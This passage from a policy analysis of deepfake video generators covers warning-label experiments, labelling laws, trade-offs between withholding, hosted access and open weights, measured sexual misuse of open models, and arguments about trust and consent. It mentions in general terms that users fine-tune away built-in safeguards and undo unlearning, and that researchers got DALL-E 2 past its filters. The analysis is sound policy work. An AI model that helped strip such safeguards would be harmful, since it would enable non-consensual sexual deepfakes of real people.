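The strongest objection is that the official and the story were invented, so the video was nearly all the evidence participants had. Some might reasonably have decided that, within the story, the official probably did it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. With a real politician, viewers would have other information and might find it easier to disregard the fake.

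In the third experiment, 30 of the 50 people who saw the fake with a warning believed it was a deepfake, but only 6 of them cited the warning as their reason. The other 24 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. In the first two experiments too, more people cited the video than the warning. As generators improve and defects disappear, viewers will have to rely more on labels, and these experiments suggest that many people don't trust labels enough to do so.

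Warnings can also damage trust in real footage. In the second experiment, the general warning didn't make participants more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it lowered their belief in the person's guilt even when the footage was real. The researchers recommend against using such warnings. Falsely flagging the real video as a deepfake reduced the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A platform that applies labels based on a poor detector would therefore give some wrongdoers an excuse to dismiss real footage of them as fake.

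*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, August 2026) reports two further experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the witness's accent, expecting British viewers to find an Indian accent less credible, but viewers found that version more reliable, perhaps because flaws in an artificial voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

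In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The negative introduction and the warning each lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but the warning did more when the voiceover had praised her, probably because there was more belief left to remove. Together, the negative introduction and the warning cut the video's effect only by about half. Discrediting the speaker would also be a poor remedy in practice, since the speaker in a real deepfake is often the victim.

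A possible explanation is that people who have read about a crash want to know who was driving, and a warning about the video takes away their only answer without offering another. If so, a correction should work better when it explains what really happened, which a platform's automatic label can't do.

Labels in everyday use probably have weaker effects than these. Spearing and colleagues showed the warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video, while platforms often show a small tag that people can miss. Some studies also find that when only some posts are labelled, people assume the unlabelled ones are accurate, while others find that labels make people doubt everything. The first effect would be especially harmful on a platform that labels only a third of generated content.

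### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that it is artificial. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The original start date was 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, so a developer whose generator was already on the market on that date should check the amended text for any extra time to comply.

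China's rules go further and cover distribution as well as generation. Providers of generative AI services there already had to add both noticeable and machine-readable marks. Gao and colleagues identify China as the only country with nationwide rules that strictly require labels on AI-made content of every kind wherever it appears in public online. Platforms have had to review and label such content since September 2025, Indicator reports. The platform requirement helps cover clips from generators that don't add marks, which a law aimed only at developers can't reach.

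California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers of widely used generators to embed hidden information about a file's origin and to offer the public a free tool for detecting their generators' output. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms were due to take on their own duties in January 2027. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also adopted or prepared labelling rules.

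These laws will mostly affect people who were willing to comply anyway, since a fraudster won't disclose a deepfake just because the law requires it. Their main benefit is that they could make companies apply compatible marks and display them, which voluntary promises haven't achieved.

Early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a check of 13 AI companies in August 2026. Indicator found no dedicated public detection tool at seven of them. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image made by the company's own generator.

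## Choosing between withholding, hosted access and open weights

Request filters, account bans and consent checks work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Users who download the weights can turn off most of these safeguards. A developer can also withhold its model or give access only to a few chosen people.

### What the developer keeps under each option

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release options on six levels, based on generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022. From most closed to most open, they are fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, an interface for other developers (an API), downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to study but give the developer less control over misuse.

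The table below separates two cases that Solaiman groups under "fully closed", because a developer that publishes a paper without the model still releases some information.

| Option | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All use, since only staff have access | Everything | Everything |
| Paper without the model | Staff use, but not who copies the method | The model | Nothing in the paper |
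| Access for selected testers | Testers' requests and videos | The model, its filters and the list of testers | A tester's access |
| Hosted product | Every request, video and account | The model, its filters and its features | Access, for one user or for everyone |
| Hosted interface for other developers | Requests, but often not the person behind them | The model, its filters and the contract | A customer's access |
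| Open weights | Little beyond download counts | Only future versions | Nothing that people have downloaded |

None of these options lets a developer recall a video that a user has already saved. The options in the middle rows also depend on people following the rules. Testers can share their passwords or screens, and a customer of the hosted interface can build an app whose users the developer never sees. Some developers make people apply before they can download the weights. Solaiman considers this unreliable, since an approved user can send the files to somebody else, though it still creates a barrier.

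A developer can also start with limited access and widen it in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks in between. In early 2024, it let only selected professionals and security experts try the first Sora, according to RetailWire, and opened it to the public later that year. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights afterward, but they leaked 12 days later. A staged release therefore works only if the developer can keep the files secure long enough to study the risks, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

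### Withheld models and what followed

In 2022, Google announced Imagen Video, which turned a written description into 5.3 seconds of silent video at 1280 by 768 pixels. According to Google Research's *Imagen Video*, the company worried that people could use it to make fake, hateful or explicit content. In internal tests, filters on requests and finished videos could remove much of the explicit and violent material, but Google found social biases and stereotypes harder to detect. It decided not to release the model or its code "until these concerns are mitigated". Meta was already letting people sign up for a rival system, according to TechRadar's *Google’s new AI lets you turn words into HD videos*.

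*VGMShield* (February 2024) listed seven open-source video generators. One of them, Stable Video Diffusion, generated 25 frames at 1024 by 576 pixels from a single image, far fewer than the 128 frames Google's Imagen Video had generated more than a year earlier. Google later chose hosted access for its video models Veo and Omni.

Image generators went from being withheld to being published faster than video generators did. Google Research also withheld the code and a public demonstration of its image generator, Imagen, unveiled in May 2022, because of possible misuse. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion that August.

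Microsoft's VASA-1, announced in April 2024, animates a single photograph of a face to match a voice recording. The Stack reported that the company had "no plans" to release a demonstration, an API or a product, and Biometric Update reported that Microsoft gave possible impersonation as the reason. RetailWire quotes the company as saying it would wait "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly". Nobody could be certain of that, so outsiders cannot tell from this condition when Microsoft should release the model. Meta set a more testable condition for a speech model, which it withheld until people could detect synthetic speech more easily.

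Microsoft did publish a detailed paper. *VASA-1* (2024) describes the design, the size of each network and the training, which took about ten days on a workstation with four graphics cards. It also reports that a version trained on a tenth of the data still matched lips to speech better than earlier methods.

Public alternatives appeared quickly. In June 2024, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) released the source code for *Hallo*, a generator that also animates a portrait from a recording. It builds on a different method, Alibaba's EMO, so it would probably have appeared whatever Microsoft did. In November, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) released code for *JoyVASA*, which generates facial movement in much the same way as VASA-1, and they credit Microsoft's paper for the approach. According to *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), two successors to Hallo carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter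 the code for almost any purpose.

Withholding VASA-1 may still have delayed the spread of its most dangerous ability, generating video fast enough for a live call. The model could produce up to 40 frames a second with a delay of 170 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. Cao and colleagues still listed real-time performance as future work. Microsoft could also use the closed model defensively. It trained a detector that distinguished VASA-1's videos from real ones 97.8% of the time and was using the model's output to train more general detectors.

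These cases show that the delay from withholding a model usually lasts months rather than years. They can't show how much harm the delay prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have misused Imagen Video or VASA-1.

### What people build on open-weight models

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of misuse after open release. It examines which open-weight video generators people use to make sexual content, and whether the developers' choices explain the pattern.

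They began by searching Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, for every general-purpose video generator from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They found ten families, each including all of one developer's versions of a model and everything other people have derived from them. Most derived versions come from fine-tuning, which is training a copy further on a small amount of extra material, such as sexual videos.

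The researchers explored more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but few allowed them to count anything. They chose six Reddit forums (three for ordinary AI art and three for sexual content), an archive site, and Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned for sexual content. On Reddit, they counted the search results for each family's name. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the sexual-content filter off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. For videos on Civitai, they counted the results of three explicit search terms for each family and compared them with the number of videos that remained when the filter was on.

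| Model family | Search results on Reddit: ordinary / sexual | Models on Civitai and the archive: ordinary / sexual | Videos on Civitai: ordinary / sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | — |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |
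| The other six | 40.7% / 7.9% | 23.8% / 8.5% | under 0.1% / under 0.1% |

Two model families, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, account for about 86% of the results on the sexual forums. Wan alone accounts for 62% of the sexual models and 94% of the sexual videos.

### How far the counts support the conclusion

Kamachee and colleagues also conclude that people use all four named families disproportionately for sexual content. They divide a family's share of sexual material by its share of ordinary material, and count a ratio above 1 as disproportionate. Only Wan is above 1 on every measure. The other three are each above 1 on only one measure, and LTX-Video's share of sexual results on Reddit is a small fraction of its share of ordinary results there.

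Even for Wan, the evidence of a special link with sexual content is mixed. Its share of sexual videos on Civitai is only 1.04 times its share of ordinary ones. That ratio understates the difference a little, because Wan already makes 90.6% of the ordinary videos, so the ratio can't exceed 1.10. All the other families together made 9.4% of the ordinary videos and 5.9% of the sexual ones, so Wan does lean towards sexual content, but most of its dominance comes from being the most popular open model for everything. The lean is stronger on Reddit and among fine-tuned models. It could mean that Alibaba's safeguards were weak, or that Wan was the best open model at depicting people.

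The counts can also include search results that aren't evidence of abuse, such as complaints and requests for help, and short names such as "Wan" and "Mochi" may match unrelated posts. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers avoided looking for sexual deepfakes and assumed that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use against real people. That is plausible, since the same ability produces both kinds of video, but many of the videos may show invented characters or consenting adults. The study also covers only English-language sites and dates from late 2025, before the current generation of models.

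For comparison, the researchers ran the Reddit search for Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted generator, which allowed some sexual content. They report a ratio of 0.58 for Grok, against 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. But the paper's main results give 2.54 for Wan and 1.90 for Stable Video Diffusion, both about 1.8 times the values in the Grok comparison, and the researchers don't explain the difference. If the same adjustment applies to Grok, its ratio would be about 1.06 on the scale of the main results, which would no longer suggest that people use it less for sexual content than for other things.

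Hosting a model protects people only if the developer uses the control it provides. Weeks after the researchers collected their data, users of Grok's image editor were making up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also cites reports that people have used Google's and OpenAI's hosted models to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. A company that hosts its model can still stop such use, whereas Alibaba can do nothing about copies of Wan that people have downloaded.

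### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues argue that image generators had already shown this pattern in 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 that April as a hosted service. The company removed sexual content from the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual deepfakes of particular people.

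Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images that contained sexual content and some child sexual abuse material. Stability AI included a licence and a filter for sexual images, but users could turn off the filter, and the company could hardly enforce the licence on people whose use it couldn't see. By September, a new technique let users teach the model a particular person's face from three to five photographs. Versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making sexual deepfakes.

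This comparison supports hosted access, but the two models differed in several ways besides hosting. OpenAI also filtered DALL-E 2's training data, and people who wanted sexual images had little reason to try to get past its filters once Stable Diffusion was available. If Stability AI had kept its model closed, more of them might have tried.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion come closer to a controlled test, because one company, Stability AI, published all their weights. It filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it appears to have included such content again when training SDXL, released in July 2023.

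| Version | Sexual models on Civitai | Ratio of sexual to ordinary models | Results for three explicit search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 | more than 179,000 |
| 2.x, adult content filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL, filtering unclear | 19,015 | 0.69 | at least 300,000 |

The number of sexual models fell about 200-fold from version 1 to version 2, but not all of that fall was due to filtering. The ratios imply that the number of ordinary models also fell about 80-fold, from roughly 76,000 to about 930. Version 2 was unpopular in general, and users complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as at sexual images. The ratio of sexual to ordinary models fell by about 60%, which is a better estimate of the effect of filtering, though it may be too low if the missing sexual content also drove away users who made ordinary images.

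A fall in the use of version 2 also doesn't mean that abuse fell, because people could keep using version 1. The filter probably kept people who wanted sexual content on the older model for about eight months, until SDXL arrived.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer that plans to publish weights needs safeguards built into the model itself, because users can easily switch off separate ones. Filtering the training data is the best established built-in safeguard. A user who wants sexual video from a well-filtered model first has to train it on such video, which takes material, computing time and some skill.

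Filtering training data doesn't always work. In its report on Wan 2.1, Alibaba says in a single sentence that it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered it. Wan still became the leading open model for sexual video. Alibaba didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details, so nobody outside the company knows whether it set the threshold too loosely or users restored the ability by fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues cite research that found some image generators could produce child sexual abuse material even after filtering.

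Developers can also suppress an ability after training, a process called unlearning. Users can partly undo most current methods with unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning. Newer methods are designed to make the ability harder to reteach. In the strongest result that Kamachee and colleagues cite, a model resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content but could still learn from harmless images. Such resistance makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, since a determined user can train for longer. Most of this research used image generators, though the same methods apply to video.

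Testing an open model has to include attempts to remove its safeguards, because users can retrain it. Testers can imitate a hosted model's users with prompts alone, but a developer that tests an open model this way will miss the most likely route to abuse. The developer could fine-tune a copy on lawful adult material and measure how many training steps it takes to restore the model's ability to generate such material. It can't run the same test for child abuse material without legal permission.

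Few developers report doing any of this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences for all ten families and wrote to every developer. Only the team behind CogVideoX answered, saying briefly that it had filtered its data and tested for sexual content. The only published mention of filtering was a single sentence from Alibaba, and only NVIDIA's report on its Cosmos models described tests for sexual content. No report mentioned unlearning, a staged release or tests that included fine-tuning. Five of the ten licences prohibit sexual deepfakes. Some developers may have done more than they reported in English, but outsiders can't credit them with safeguards they don't disclose.

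An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

Flaws found after a model's weights are published are hard to fix. Researchers reported in December 2023 that the training dataset LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material, and its creators released a cleaned version in August 2024. People still use models trained on the original. The host of a closed model could have retrained it and replaced it for every user at once.

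### Whether friction helps when other models are available

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's safeguards can reduce misuse even if people can download another model without them. They cite online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined people could still find it. They add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so small obstacles should deter a good number of them.

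But teenagers rarely have to overcome those obstacles themselves, because they use nudification apps whose makers have already adapted a model and made it easy to use. One skilled person can therefore remove a safeguard for thousands of unskilled users. The paper cites figures from the research company Graphika showing that 34 providers of synthetic sexual imagery had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

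Safeguards in the weights are still worth having, because they make such an app harder to build and may force its makers to use an older, less convincing model. They work much better if every developer of a leading open model adopts them, since app makers will choose whichever model is easiest to adapt.

### What model-sharing sites can do

Most misuse of open models relies on versions that other people have fine-tuned, and those people need somewhere to share them. In 2024, users of the model-sharing site Civitai trained about 446,000 small add-ons that adapt a model to a particular subject or style. Such sites can ban models designed for sexual deepfakes, and can search for and remove them without waiting for a complaint.

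In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people. Some makers of sexual deepfakes responded by archiving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to Hugging Face, whose rules prohibit sexual content made without consent. Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A ban on one site therefore mostly moves the models to other sites, unless those sites enforce similar rules.

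In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with sexual deepfakes and found more than 29,000 models. Some of the terms were ordinary words such as "realistic", so many of these models may be harmless. The results are more useful as a list for moderators to check than as a count of abusive models.

Bans on models of particular people will probably protect fewer victims from fake video than from fake images. An image generator may need an add-on that has learned a person's face, but an image-to-video model can start from a single photograph. For video, sites that host add-ons need to focus on those that restore or improve a model's ability to make sexual content.

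Companies other than model-sharing sites could also intervene. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes, including training datasets, app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. Civitai's ban shows that payment companies can make a site change its policy when its own rules have not.

### The case for open weights

Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments, which hosted access allows only in part. Much of the best evidence on realistic video depends on such access, including Shykula and colleagues' comparison of text-to-video with image-to-video. By contrast, nobody can repeat the audits of Sora 2. A developer can give researchers special access to a hosted model, but it can also shut out its critics.

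Openness also spreads power. Only a few companies have the data and computing power to train a leading generator, and if all of them keep their models closed, they decide what everyone else may make. Solaiman points out that these companies are mostly based in a few places but serve the whole world, and that they impose their own values through their filters. A filter that blocks all nudity also blocks legitimate work about the body. With open weights, a small company can build a product for a language or community that the large ones neglect, without the risk that a supplier will raise its prices or shut down.

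Hosted access also reduces privacy, because the records that help a host catch abusers show what its other users are working on. A hospital making a training film from recordings of patients, or a journalist reconstructing an event from a source's footage, may not be able to send that material to another company. With open weights, they can keep it on their own machines.

Cost is a weaker argument for open weights. Running a model at home helps people who make a lot of video, because they pay no fee per clip. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so someone who wants a few clips may find it cheaper to pay Google about a dollar for 15 seconds than to buy a graphics card.

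Despite their findings, Kamachee and colleagues don't call for a ban on powerful open models. They consider such models probably inevitable and useful for safety research, and argue that better safeguards could prevent much of the harm.

The benefits of open weights also differ by model. Researchers studying detection or bias can often learn what they need from an open model that is a generation old, while the newest model may add most to the realism of a deepfake. A developer could therefore offer its best model as a hosted service and publish the weights later, once competitors have published equally capable models and it has tested whether its own safeguards survive fine-tuning. The longer wait would be a real loss for independent researchers and small companies, but a developer can't recall weights after publishing them.

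## Judging whether a release is justified

Whatever form of access a developer chooses, it has to judge whether the harm from a release is acceptable given what people would gain. Some misuse would happen anyway with existing tools, so the developer should count only the harm the release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk and sets out a six-step test for estimating it.

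### The added-harm test

Kapoor and colleagues designed the test for models with open weights, but a developer can apply it to a hosted service too. The comparison can be with older software, a rival's model, or a more restricted release of the same model. The steps are:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A teenager and a state propaganda agency need different things from a generator.
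2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as moderation and criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added harm, since platforms and lawmakers will respond to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

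The researchers used these steps to check seven published studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It established a baseline by finding that less than 1% of the material on the forums it studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also traced most of the generated material to Stable Diffusion and examined the weaknesses of possible defences. The other six studies may have been right about the danger, but they didn't show that open models added to it.

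### Why sexual deepfakes and fabricated news come out differently

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to altered sexual images, and the same steps work for video. The table compares that case with fabricated news footage.

| Step | Sexual deepfakes | Fabricated news |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups depict people they know, or celebrities | Propagandists and people seeking views fake an event or a statement |
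| Existing risk | Photo editing and face swaps; one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women | Mostly real footage with a false caption |
| Existing defences | Takedowns and criminal law, which mostly act after the victim has suffered | Fact-checks, rival reports and distrust of unknown sources |
| Evidence of added harm | Strong: unskilled people can now depict a particular person | Weak: fakes often pass as real, but their measured effects on opinion are small |
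| Ease of defence | Hard, because the software runs on ordinary computers | Easier for public events, which other people can check |
| Main uncertainty | How much a new model adds to the open ones already in use | Whether experiments with older, cruder fakes still hold |

Kapoor and colleagues found that open models add considerably to the harm from sexual images. Making such images in Photoshop took skill, but anyone can use an open model once somebody has tuned it to a particular person. The researchers considered it infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, some of which run on a phone, but thought that sites could and should remove the versions made for abuse.

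The added harm also depends on the release. A new open-weight generator that is no better than Alibaba's Wan, which already dominates sexual video made with open models, adds less harm than Wan did. One that produces more realistic faces or a convincing voice adds more. A hosted generator that depicts only people who have enrolled on camera adds very little.

Fabricated news is a weaker argument against release because making the footage is seldom the hard part. Kapoor and colleagues criticise a 2023 study of AI-written propaganda on these grounds. It showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but didn't examine whether the propaganda works or what it costs to distribute. Propagandists also have to run fake accounts and avoid moderation, which probably costs more than the writing. If a campaign spends $10,000 of its $100,000 budget on content, free content cuts its costs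 by only 10%.

Video is harder to fake by hand than text, so a video generator could save a propagandist more work than a text generator. But putting a new caption on an old clip is free, and it works for most explosions, floods and riots. It doesn't work for showing a particular minister saying particular words, or a particular landmark burning. A developer that wants to know how much deception its model adds should therefore test those cases rather than generic disasters.

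The test has limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't compare the harm of a release with its benefits, or with the downsides of not releasing. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of. It also can't make model developers and social media platforms act together, even when it shows that they need to.

Its result also depends on the baseline, which changes with every release. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 5% to the existing harm, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they increase the harm by 63%. A developer can guard against this by comparing its model with both the best tool available today and the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

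### Arguments about knowledge and trust

The test works best on individual threats, but many lawyers and philosophers worry about a loss that no single fake causes. In 2019, the law professors Chesney and Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", warned that deepfakes could distort democratic debate, manipulate elections and undermine public safety, according to the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) cites one of their scenarios, a fake video of an American general burning a Koran in Afghanistan.

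The philosopher Regina Rini is more worried that people will stop believing real recordings. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Rini notes that most of what anyone knows comes from what other people say. Recordings make this testimony more reliable in two ways. They correct particular lies, as when an Oval Office tape showed in 1974 that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate investigation. They also discourage lying in general, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it. Rini considers this second effect more important.

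She expects the damage to come through public disputes over particular recordings. For example, a politician is caught on tape and calls the recording a deepfake, experts disagree for weeks, and people side with their party. After a few such disputes, viewers treat a recording as just another claim, only as reliable as whoever supplied it. People then have less reason to be careful when they testify, since they can dismiss any recording that contradicts them.

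Photographs have been easy to fake for decades without any such collapse. Rini replies to this objection that recordings feel more like reality than still pictures do, so losing faith in them would matter more. She also argues that AI makes it easy for a forger to answer doubts. Someone who doubts one recording can ask for a second, which until recently was strong evidence. This argument is stronger now than it was in 2020, because some generators can keep a face consistent across camera angles, so a forger can supply the second angle too. People who doubted a photograph could also fall back on video, but Rini told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that it wasn't clear to her what they could fall back on when they doubted video.

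Don Fallis, another philosopher, makes the more precise claim in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the idea with Fallis's example of snakes. The colours of a venomous coral snake warn predators away, but some harmless king snakes have similar colours. The more of these king snakes there are, the less the colours indicate whether a snake is dangerous.

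Fallis uses a measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. For a video that seems to show an event, it is

log₂ [P(event, given the video) / P(event)]

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a senator took a bribe, and a 50% chance that footage comes out if he did. If he didn't, the chance that somebody circulates a convincing fake is 1 in 10,000 when faking is hard and 1 in 100 when it is easy. A viewer who sees such a video should be about 98% sure of the bribe when faking is hard and 34% sure when it is easy. The information the video gives about the bribe falls from 6.6 bits to 5.1. The video is still useful evidence when faking is easy, but the senator is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

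Harris argues that the probable existence of fakes in an environment is enough to threaten knowledge there, even for someone who happens to watch only real videos.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, considers these fears exaggerated. He argues that people have always relied on photographers, editors and publishers to follow rules against faking, as well as on the camera itself, so deepfakes weaken a practice whose rules people already broke in many ways. He notes that Fallis describes a change of degree, which doesn't support talk of losing touch with reality.

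His historical evidence is strong. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold pictures of "spirits", a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any more. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the late nineteenth century, and the practice became rare only after press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and used "faker" as an insult. Trust recovered more because social rules changed than because cameras improved. Sorell (2022) also challenges Rini and Fallis in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, arguing that deepfakes aren't particularly well suited to producing believable political lies.

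Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He pointed to a crude 2022 fake of Ukraine's president, in which the head sat off-centre on the neck, and stressed that good deepfakes needed large sets of images and considerable skill, but a current generator needs only one photograph. His argument from social rules doesn't depend on fakes being bad, but those rules worked on press photographers because they had names, employers and reputations to lose, which anonymous accounts don't have.

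As a result, viewers will probably keep trusting footage from organisations with a record of accuracy but lose trust in clips from strangers. Habgood-Coote could call this an ordinary adjustment. Rini would consider it a serious loss, because recordings are most valuable when they let someone without a reputation contradict someone powerful. In 2018, a senior Japanese finance official denied a reporter's accusation of sexual harassment, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he soon had to resign. Today, he could more plausibly claim that such a recording was fake.

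The loss of trust in recordings is hard to attribute to any one generator. People distrust recordings because convincing fakes exist, so withholding one of several similar generators would barely change their attitude. The loss of trust is therefore a weak reason to withhold a particular model, but a good reason for developers to agree on shared rules.

### Arguments about the person depicted

De Ruiter asks whether deepfakes are wrong in themselves, apart from their effects on the public, and concludes that they are morally suspect but not always wrong. The technology is most useful when someone can't or won't appear in a recording. It can restore the voice of a patient who can no longer speak, or show a person saying something they would refuse to say.

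De Ruiter judges a particular deepfake by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. In her view, the first factor makes the wrong of deepfakes distinctive. Because people's faces and voices are central to who they are to others, she argues that everyone should have a basic right not to be realistically portrayed in ways they would not accept.

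Sexual deepfakes that only their maker sees are a harder case, and they raise a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Öhman called the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it is permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance who never agreed to it. Making a sexual deepfake of that acquaintance and never showing it to anyone seems only to give the fantasy a visible form, yet most people think it is wrong. They have to give up one of these judgements or find a moral difference between the two acts.

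Öhman argues that one private deepfake may resemble one private fantasy, but sexual deepfakes as a social practice overwhelmingly target women and help to degrade them. This explains why the practice is bad, but does less to explain why a particular victim, who might be a man, can object on his or her own behalf. Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, identifies a similar gap in other common objections, since nobody abused the person in front of a camera and harm to viewers isn't harm to the person shown. According to Stone, in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn argues that using anyone's likeness in such material requires permission.

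Philosophers still disagree about whether making a fake video of someone wrongs them if it is never shared. A developer doesn't have to settle this, because it can't tell which users will keep a video to themselves and because, unlike a fantasy, a video kept private can still leak.

On de Ruiter's and Benn's accounts, a sexual deepfake is wrong even when it is labelled as fake, because it uses someone's likeness in a way that person would refuse. It can also do practical damage. Rini describes a 2018 Reddit post requesting a fake sexual video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, in which the poster predicted, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Watermarks and provenance metadata therefore help partly with fabricated news but do almost nothing about sexual deepfakes, which call for consent checks and refusals.

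### Four defences of release

Developers often argue that if they don't release a generator, someone else will. This is a serious point when at least three leading systems are about equally good. But a rival's later release only reduces the harm added by an earlier one. If a model would enable 1,000 new sexual deepfakes a month and a rival would match it in six months, releasing it now adds about 6,000 deepfakes, and as many victims if each shows a different person. The rival's release also reduces the benefits of releasing first, because users who could soon get the same tool elsewhere gain little from this one. And if every company releases its generator for this reason, each helps make the others' prediction true.

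The developer can answer that waiting would lose it customers and protect nobody, because it can't control its rivals. That is a fair reply if a comparable model with equally weak safeguards is already available, but not if the developer only predicts that one will appear. A developer that believes this argument could commit to releasing a risky feature only after a comparable one is on the market. It would still have to justify leaving out safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm when they publish the weights of a realistic video model without filtering its training data or building in enough protection. This is true even if a rival is careless.

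Another defence places responsibility on the user who makes the harmful video. The user is certainly responsible, and usually the most to blame, but a company that can foresee a misuse and cheaply prevent it is also responsible if it fails to do so. Habgood-Coote's account of recordings supports this, because it draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's view that people who rely on an instrument may hold its makers and operators, as well as its users, to proper standards.

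Defenders reply that nobody blames camera makers or Photoshop for what people do with them. The comparison is reasonable for an editing program that a customer runs at home, but a hosted generator receives each request and makes the video itself. Models with open weights fall between these two cases. Rules that made their developers answer for every later use would be nearly impossible to meet, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but developers can still control what they train the model on and what they test before publishing. Kapoor and colleagues want them to state which safety measures they have taken and which they are leaving to the companies that build on the model, so that nobody assumes someone else has taken them.

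Some developers say that society needs time to adapt, and that people should see imperfect fakes now rather than perfect ones later. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 rested partly on this idea. Early release can reveal problems that no laboratory would find, but people are harmed in the process. Some kinds of adaptation are themselves harmful. If viewers learn to doubt every recording, that is the outcome Rini warned about. Adaptation can also be slow. Newspapers took decades to change their habits, and American courts have put their own rules on deepfakes on hold.

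The developer can reply that other companies' models will force people to adapt anyway, and that it is better for a careful company to warn them first. But much of the adaptation doesn't need a public release. Microsoft used videos from VASA-1, the talking-face model it withheld, to train detectors. A developer could also give clips to platforms, fact-checkers and courts months before it lets the public make any. If it still uses adaptation to justify a release, it should name the change it is waiting for, such as platforms labelling most of the clips its model makes, and check whether it happens.

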